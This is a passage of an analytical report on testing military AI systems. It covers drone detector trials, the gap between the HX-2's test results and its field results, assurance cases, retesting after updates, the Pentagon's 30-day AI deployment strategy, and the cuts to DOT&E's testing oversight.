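In total, the drone found 103 of 120 vehicles, modestly fewer than the roughly 111 that the predictions implied. The total doesn't show where the problem is. The first two rows match their predictions, but in the third, a result of 18 or fewer would occur less than once in 1,000 such samples if the true rate were 85 percent. The brigade can keep relying on the test for midday flights while testers find out what is different about dusk.

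It is difficult to know how many vehicles were there, because enemy tanks don't carry trackers. The brigade can estimate the number from wrecks, later reconnaissance flights or other sensors, or it can drive some of its own vehicles, fitted with trackers, through the area. Even so, field rates will tend to look too good, because some vehicles will go unnoticed.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a civilian study of chat assistants, comes close to a model for this procedure. It describes an evaluator that predicts which version of an assistant will engage users more. The researchers froze it and then checked it against later randomised experiments on real users, without adjusting it or choosing which cases to count. The study has 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, but 286 of them belong to a set that includes data from the evaluator's development, so only the other 203 really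 test prediction. The procedure is harder for an army, which can't fight the same battle with two versions of a detector, than for an internet company, which can run new experiments on its users all year.

### The few published comparisons

No published study seems to have compared, condition by condition, a military AI system's test scores before fielding with the same version's later results in the field, though classified studies may exist. Project Maven's accuracy fell between Afghanistan and the Philippines, but that is a difference between two places rather than between a test and the field.

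The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, comes closest to a public case. It uses AI to find and follow targets, although a pilot confirms the choice of target. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reported that the drone made 17 hits in 17 launches at the German army's Munster training area in October 2025. Helsing (2026) described the drone's hit rates in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya as at or very close to 100 percent.

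The results reported from Ukraine were much worse. A Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded hits on 5 of 14 targets, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. Other newspapers published the same figure, but they probably drew on the same data, so the reports count as one measurement. Helsing objected that too few drones had flown to produce reliable statistics, and that lower hit rates are common in combat, according to Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026).

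Helsing is right that the sample is too small to give a precise hit rate, since 5 hits in 14 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. But the sample is large enough to show that the hit rate differed between the two places. If a hit had been equally likely in both, all nine misses would have fallen among the Ukrainian attempts only about once in 10,000 times.

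The cause of the gap is less clear. Militarnyi lists an unstable video link, limited ability to acquire targets and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming. Software versions, targets and crews may also have differed between Munster and the front. The comparison is therefore evidence that tests of the whole drone predicted its early field results poorly, but it is only weak evidence about the drone's AI.

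The hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, only 25 percent of the drones launched, according to a German ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post. If 36 percent of those hit, the hit rate would be 36 percent per launch but 9 percent per drone, and a report that gives only "the hit rate" could mean either. The 25 and 36 percent figures may come from different trials, so the 9 percent is an illustration rather than an estimate.

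Later accounts are more favourable but no easier to use as evidence. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, a weak source that gives no count, reports that soldiers in a UNITED24 video put their success rate at about 80 percent. A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched a crew choose a day with good weather, fail to start the motor at first, launch, and then abort when clouds returned. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment and credited the weather. If crews fly mostly on clear days, their field hit rate will mostly reflect performance in clear weather. UNITED24 Media reports that some users flew the HX-2 for reconnaissance in a US Army exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, and a hit rate doesn't measure reconnaissance.

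Civilian evidence also gives reason for caution. In the mine study, which followed systems for nearly three years, the usual method, testing on a random share of the same recordings, overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41 and failed to predict which configurations would do best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general gap between evaluations and real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

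Secrecy is the obvious reason military studies are scarce. The German armed forces at first declined to comment on the leaked Munster results, citing security. Suppliers also have little reason to publish a disappointing comparison, and by the time enough field data exist, they have often replaced the tested version.

A good test can also look like a poor predictor because forces mostly field systems that did well in tests, so nobody learns how the others would have performed. Suppose test scores and field performance have a correlation of 0.7 across all candidate systems, where 1 is a perfect match, and both follow a bell curve. If a force fields only the top tenth by test score, the correlation among the fielded systems falls to about 0.37, because their scores are so similar. In late 2025, the Virtus drone, a rival to the HX-2, missed both its targets in a trial in Kenya and failed twice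 in Germany, according to The Jerusalem Post. Virtus ranked below the HX-2 in those tests, but outsiders can't check the ranking without a comparable field figure for Virtus.

Two German one-way attack drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026, and first deliveries were planned by the end of that year (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). If the German procurement office recorded the results separately for each test condition, it could compare them with performance in the field once troops start using the drones.

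### Combining cheap and expensive tests

Because field data are scarce, testers use substitutes that range from stored video to full trials. Engineers call how closely each one matches real operations its fidelity. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, tracks them and plots them on a map. For people, the researchers used the original video and two blurred versions as three levels of fidelity. For vehicles, they used a Ryze Tello, a small drone with a low-resolution camera, and a Parrot ANAFI, which has higher resolution and better viewing angles.

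They also drew a heat map of where in the picture the detector missed or misplaced objects. Most errors were near the edges. Finding this in a cheap test is very useful, because testers can then place vehicles near the edge of the frame in the expensive trial. A heat map also gives government testers a summary of a supplier's results when the supplier won't release the underlying data.

The paper calls for methods that combine such results into one estimate, but doesn't calculate one. An invented example with the same two drones shows how such a method could work. Suppose testers film 1,000 scenes with the cheap drone, and the detector finds the vehicle in 80 percent of them. They also film a random 50 of those scenes with the better drone. The detector finds 41 vehicles in the cheap drone's video of these 50 scenes and 44 in the better drone's. The better camera adds six percentage points,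 so the combined estimate for it is 80 + 6 = 86 percent. This is lower than the 88 percent from the 50 scenes alone because those scenes happened to be slightly easier than average.

The cheap scenes help only if the two sets of results agree closely, scene by scene. Suppose the detector found the same 41 vehicles in both videos and three more only in the better one. The combined estimate then has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 9 for the 50 expensive scenes alone. If the totals were the same but the detector found eight vehicles only with the better camera and five only with the cheap one, the margin would rise to about 14 points, so adding 1,000 cheap scenes would make the estimate worse. Giving the cheap results less weight would limit the damage, but in this case the best weight is almost zero.

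Testers should drop a cheap test from the estimate when it reaches that point. They should also stop using it to choose between versions if it ranks them differently from realistic trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a common cheap test that measures how far a robot model's actions differ from recorded human demonstrations. Across six versions of a model and three kinds of task, this score had an average correlation of only 0.31 with success on real robots, while a simulation made to look like the real scene had a correlation of 0.92. The score probably did badly because a robot can pick up a cup in several good ways, and the score penalises all but the recorded one. With only six versions, neither correlation is precise, but the gap is wide. A test that is useless for choosing between versions may still be worth running to catch crashes and other gross faults.

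Testers can also use a quick test to settle only the clear cases. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) does this for robot models that engineers have compressed. It measures how much compression changes a model's outputs on a fixed set of recordings. If the change is below a lower limit, the method predicts that the model will still work, and if it is above an upper limit, it predicts that the model will do worse. Models that fall between the limits get a full test. The researchers fix both limits before they see how the new models perform. If they later adjust the limits using those results, they need to check the new limits on other models. The same approach would suit a drone program that receives a newly compressed detector every month and can run only a few test flights.

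### From a test result to a claim about the field

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument that links the two. Testers tend to put most of their effort into the evidence and often leave the argument unwritten. For the drone, the claim might be that the brigade's drones will find at least 90 percent of armoured vehicles inside the operating envelope. The trial result supports this claim only if several premises are true.

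| Premise | Support for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The fielded drone matches the test article | Version records | The supplier has updated the detector since the trial |
| The passes represent the envelope | A count of passes in each condition | No vehicle was moving |
| The scoring is correct | An audit of the oracle | The camera alignment was off |
| There were enough passes | 270 of 300 supports a rate of at least about 87 percent, with 95 percent confidence | The claim is 90 percent |
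| The brigade will stay inside the envelope | Orders and crew training | Crews fly in fog because they have nothing else |
| The enemy won't change the conditions | Intelligence reports | Tank crews start using nets |

Writing out the premises shows that one fails, because 270 detections are too few to support the claim of 90 percent. The brigade has to lower its claim or fly more passes. Doubts about the premises also accumulate. If six independent premises are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74 percent.

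Richard and colleagues regard the argument connecting evidence to claims as the weak point, particularly for AI agents. Confidence has no basis when a claim lacks evidence, and testing is unfocused when there is no claim to test. They worry most about a program that has both but no sound argument between them, because its paperwork looks complete. A detector that engineers have frozen has the same problem to a lesser degree. The last two premises in the table concern what people will do after the trial, so extra passes can't support them. The HX-2 may have failed at the same point, since the count of 17 hits at Munster could be entirely accurate even if front-line conditions were nothing like those in the trial.

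### Can an assurance case justify anything?

Critics object that people often write these cases after the real decision, to defend it. The best-known example is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The people who wrote its safety case, a kind of assurance case, had missed the danger. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as a paper exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe.

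Defenders reply that a decision made without a written case rests on the same premises, but nobody can see them. An outsider who reads the drone's case can ask why no vehicle was moving, but would find much less to question in a report that read "passed, 90 percent". This seems right, but a case gives little protection if only its writers read it, which is a reason to publish or at least circulate it.

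Supporters also propose that a program set the claim and the acceptance threshold before the trial, list the findings that would make it withdraw the claim, and pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument. The Nimrod case shows the limits of outside review, because an independent adviser supported signing off the case without checking it properly. A program could run a known-fault trial on its reviewers by inserting a false premise into some of the cases they review, such as a test on the wrong software version, and counting how many they catch. If reviewers approve most of the flawed cases, their approval is weak evidence that a case is sound.

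## How long does a test result stay valid, and who checks it?

Some premises in the drone's assurance case can become false after the trial ends. Suppose the supplier retrains the detector in March, the brigade moves from farmland to forest in May, and enemy crews start covering their tanks with nets in June. By then, the January result is evidence only about an earlier version of the detector, used on farmland against tanks without nets.

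### Which changes call for which tests

The safest rule would be to repeat the whole trial after every change. With one drone, that takes forty evenings, so if the supplier sent monthly updates, the next one would always arrive before the testers had finished. Testers can save time by working out which results a change could affect. The table lists a suggested minimum retest for each kind of change, but these are not official rules.

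| Change | What it could affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector | Any earlier result | Replay all recorded passes, run the withheld images, then fly the weakest combinations |
| Engineers compress it for a smaller computer | Distant targets and processing speed | Replay on the new computer at its working temperature, then fly the 3 km passes |
| The drone gets a new camera | Every image the detector receives | Fly all twelve combinations, because the recordings came from the old camera |
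| The brigade moves to a new theatre | Detections and false alarms | Label local images, then fly over local terrain and civilian traffic |
| The enemy adopts nets or decoys | Detection of disguised vehicles | Fly over netted vehicles and decoys, and bring back the red team |
| Different crews take over | What people do with the alarms | Repeat the trial with planted mistakes; the detector's own scores stand |
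| A planning agent gets a new tool or stored memory | The actions it can take | Rerun whole tasks in the sandbox and grade the steps |

Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates lowers the detection rate by half a percentage point, no single replay of 300 passes will reveal the loss, but by the end the detection rate will have fallen by five points. Testers should compare each update with both the previous version and the last version that passed a full trial.

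Retesting can also lag behind changes to a system. The US military's Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector completed an operational test with several services in August 2024. The program has also upgraded the detector's hardware and changed its algorithms to improve detection and reduce false alarms. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the program has yet to finish the retesting needed for an accurate evaluation. DOT&E stopped overseeing the detector in July 2025 anyway, because it considered the detector's development stable. DOT&E doesn't describe the detector as an AI system, but a program that buys a learned detector could easily end up in the same position.

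### Regression tests and staged releases

In a regression test, testers rerun tests that an earlier version passed, to see whether an update has broken anything. Suppose version 3.2 of the drone's detector found the vehicle in 272 of the 300 recorded passes, and version 3.3 finds it in 275. A pass-by-pass comparison shows that the update gained 12 detections and lost 9. Seven of the nine losses were at dusk and 3 km, where the update gained nothing, so detections there fell from 43 out of 50 to 36. Version 3.3 therefore falls below the floor of 20 out of 25 in at least one of the two combinations that make up those 50 passes.

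If the update had been equally likely to gain or lose a vehicle, seven losses and no gains would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening. Testers who look through many combinations will sometimes find such a pattern by chance, but this one is a good reason to fly the dusk passes before releasing the update.

The recordings go out of date because they show last year's terrain and enemy. The brigade can get newer evidence by running version 3.3 in shadow mode. Both versions process the same live video, but the crew sees only the old version's alarms, and the new version's go into a log. This puts nobody at risk, provided the onboard computer can run both at full speed. Shadow mode doesn't show how crews would react to the new alarms.

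The brigade then releases the update in stages, installing it on two drones first and adding more only if those two do well. It has to keep the old version ready and decide in advance which results would make it reinstall that version. The first stage will catch common faults but probably miss rare ones. A fault that occurs in one flight in 200 has a 26 percent chance of appearing in the first 60 flights and a 95 percent chance in the first 600.

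### Monitoring and expiry dates

Once every drone carries version 3.3, the brigade needs a way to notice if the detector's performance gets worse. The number of alarms isn't enough, because if it falls from ten a day to four, the enemy may have withdrawn or found better camouflage. Software can warn that recent images are darker or snowier than the test images, but it can't count the vehicles that the detector missed. To count those, the brigade can fly monthly passes over its own tracked vehicles.

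Suppose a brigade flies 25 such passes a month and orders a retest whenever the detector finds 19 vehicles or fewer. If the detector still finds 90 percent of vehicles, this check would trigger an unnecessary retest in about 3 percent of months. If the true rate has dropped to 75 percent, the check has a 62 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first month and an 86 percent chance within two. For a drop to 85 percent, the chance is only 16 percent each month, so detecting a loss that small reliably takes more passes.

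Crews can monitor only for changes that somebody anticipated, so a result also needs an expiry date. Testers can base the date on how quickly performance has declined in the past. The drone's trial supports a detection rate of at least about 87 percent. If earlier versions lost about one percentage point a month in the field, and the brigade can't accept a rate below 80 percent, the result should expire after seven months. The brigade could keep flying its drones after that date, but an official would have to renew the evidence or accept the risk in writing. A retest renews only the part it covers, so new dusk flights in July don't renew January's false-alarm count.

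### The 30-day target

American policy now leaves much less time for such checks. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. He directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to work with suppliers so that forces can have the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) "within 30 days of public release". This speed will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The office must also report monthly on how quickly the strategy's seven leading projects deploy AI.

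Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth writes that the department must eliminate blockers to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". He seems to count testing rules among the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", although the passage, read literally, could mean making tests easier to run. He also orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements".

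The board can't waive tests that Congress requires by law. For the largest weapon programs, the law requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans. But many AI systems are too cheap to count as major programs, and the main rules for testing them are in the department's own instructions and manuals. The board could apparently waive those rules, including the one that testers withhold a dataset from the developer. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn which tests it has waived.

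Thirty days is enough for some kinds of test. Testers with a working harness can rerun a question set or several hundred sandbox tasks on a new language model within days. They would struggle to recruit crews, train them, run a trial with planted mistakes and analyse the results in the same period. The thirty days start at public release, so suppliers could give testers more time by sharing the model before then. The strategy's unclassified text requires neither this nor a retest after each update, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

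### Does speed save lives or cost them?

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose the brigade's current detector misses 10 vehicles in 100, and an update would miss 5 if it is sound but 30 if it is faulty. If there is a 10 percent chance that the update is faulty, a brigade that installs it untested will miss 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5 vehicles in 100 on average. A brigade that waits will miss 2.5 more in every 100, and some of those could kill its soldiers. Waiting is better only if the chance of a fault is above 20 percent.

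This is a strong argument against running a forty-evening trial before every update, but much less so against a replay, which takes a day and would catch many faults. It also relies on treating all errors as equally serious. A brigade might reasonably accept some risk of missing more tanks, but not the same risk of a faulty weapon attacking an ambulance.

Supporters also argue that early use reveals faults that no test would find. Hegseth wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback "within days not years", and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Project Maven offers some support for the supporters' argument, since analysts using it soon discovered the flickering boxes that a test on still images would have missed. Hegseth also wants the services to share operational data. He has described much of it as "stranded" in separate programs and databases, according to Air University's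 *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Testers could use such data to keep their datasets current.

Critics worry that nobody is managing the risks of this approach. In a September 21, 2026 letter reported by Military Times, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that commanders who decide when to use an AI system need to know its operating boundaries, which they learn through testing and training. Learning from early use also works only if the people who encounter faults survive and somebody records the faults.

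Testing may not be the main cause of delay. In a December 2025 audit, GAO found that 79 major weapon programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. GAO disagrees with the programs, which often blame delays on problems that testers discover. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because testing reveals that a program began with unrealistic assumptions.

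GAO recommends involving testers earlier. It compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: bringing testers in at the start, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

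The audit is better evidence of what the policies lack than of how much time the four practices would save. GAO studied companies whose products no enemy is trying to defeat, and it checked the documents of only eight weapon programs. A November 2025 memorandum from Hegseth sets a partly different course for the Pentagon, calling for more modern test facilities but also for less test oversight and fewer test requirements. The audit doesn't assess the memorandum, which came out after GAO had sent its draft to the department.

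### Cuts at the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

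Sources disagree on how large the Pentagon's testing office was before Hegseth reorganised it. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a staff of 94, including 82 civilians. The positions listed in the appendix to GAO's June 2026 review add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. In a letter to Hegseth released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress cite the same review for a drop from 126 posts to 30. The 126 may include posts that the appendix leaves out.

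By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilians and then regained some. Most of the regained posts are in space and cyber testing. The group that oversees land warfare fell from 19 posts to 4 and had 5 in January 2026.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to the congressional letter about the review, staff could not access a central store of test data for about two months because the contractor that ran it had lost its contract. The reviewers also heard concerns that the services might be using a fast-track purchasing route to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route.

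Critics say the cuts endanger troops. In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight questions how the office can still carry out its legal duties and points out that contractors had long filled gaps in its expertise. The members of Congress complain that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

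DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 covers the first months after the cuts. In the introduction, acting director Carroll Quade writes that testers must keep pace with technologies including autonomy and AI, and that measuring operators' workload and frustration is more critical than ever as AI spreads. He also wants to use data from a system's whole life, including its early use by troops. According to the report, measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics, and the office plans to study which skills the recent cuts have left in short supply.

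The report doesn't show that testing has worsened so far. DOT&E judged the tests adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, results it considers comparable to those of the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the order, and most of those tests probably began before the order. Some of the poor ratings were given because systems went to troops before any operational test, or because test articles differed from what the troops received. Both problems also occur in AI programs.

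### The October 2026 audit of AI projects

A case for learning through use depends on somebody monitoring the system. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, offers rare evidence on whether projects plan to do so. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the services and several agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials on seven projects expected the system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment. Officials on the other three didn't know whether they would be, KJZZ reported.

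Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on four had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The four projects may be safer, but they may also be at an earlier stage or less thoroughly tested. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because a team needs to design the logs and arrange access to field data before deployment. They answered in the summer of 2025, so their projects may have made plans since.

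The ten projects weren't a random sample of the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, so the three-in-ten rate may not hold for the rest. But the office meant to help all the projects had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by then. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy writing guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had done neither by October 22.

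### What independence adds

Independence matters when a tester has to make choices, such as which conditions to test, which passes to void and which results to report. It doesn't make the measurements more accurate if the equipment is the same. Suppose a supplier's detector has a true detection rate of 88 percent and must detect 270 of 300 targets to pass. It has about a one-in-six chance of passing a single trial. If the supplier runs three trials and reports only the best, the chance of a reported pass rises to about 42 percent, even though every number in the report is true.

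Independent evaluators can also report poor results. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness DOT&E could judge in fiscal 2025, it rated only 4 as fully effective, which shows that it was still willing to give poor ratings. The rate over the previous nine years was 53 percent. If that rate still applied, 4 or fewer of 11 systems would be rated fully effective about one time in five, so the 2025 result isn't evidence that weapons have got worse.

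Besides organisational separation, evaluators need the data, expertise in the kind of system they are judging, and enough rank for program managers to listen. According to the congressional letter, GAO found that senior civilians had given the test office a more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programs. The reorganisation removed most of those civilians' posts.

Since August 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing, runs the board that removes barriers, and receives the monthly figures on deployment speed. A developmental tester who finds a fault in a model on day 28 therefore has to raise it with an organisation that wants the model in use by day 30. This doesn't prove that anyone has softened a test result.

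### Checking secret or proprietary tests

GAO's auditors and congressional staff with security clearances can read the full reports, including classified results. The law also requires DOT&E to send Congress an unclassified version of its annual report. Public access is less reliable. The members of Congress wrote that all the unclassified annual reports were gone from the office's website by July 31, 2026, and asked Hegseth to restore them.

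Testers could make a secret test easier to check without revealing its contents by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test plan before the trial. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single word of the plan would produce a different string. An auditor with security clearance could later recalculate the hash and confirm publicly that nobody had changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

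An Air Force official told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit. Testers can still learn a lot about such a model by running it on their own withheld images or tasks, but because of commercial secrecy they can't check whether its training data included similar items or whether someone had poisoned the data.

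Some suppliers run the model on their own computers and could change it without telling the buyer. Testers can check for this by sending the same 200 private questions every morning and investigating any sudden change in the answers. A better safeguard is a contract that requires the supplier to announce every new version, provide access to the old one for comparison, and allow test results to be published. Agencies could copy good clauses from one another, but GAO found in a review of AI purchasing that the Pentagon and three other agencies weren't prepared to share what they had learned, because their policies didn't require them to collect it.

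Even for a classified system with a proprietary model, the Pentagon could usually publish which version it tested and when, the number of independent trials, who scored them, whether the system met a threshold fixed beforehand, and when the result expires. These details would not reveal to an enemy, for example, the range at which a detector fails. Readers could see when a force was relying on an old result or an untested version, but they would have to trust auditors with security clearances to judge whether the test conditions were realistic.
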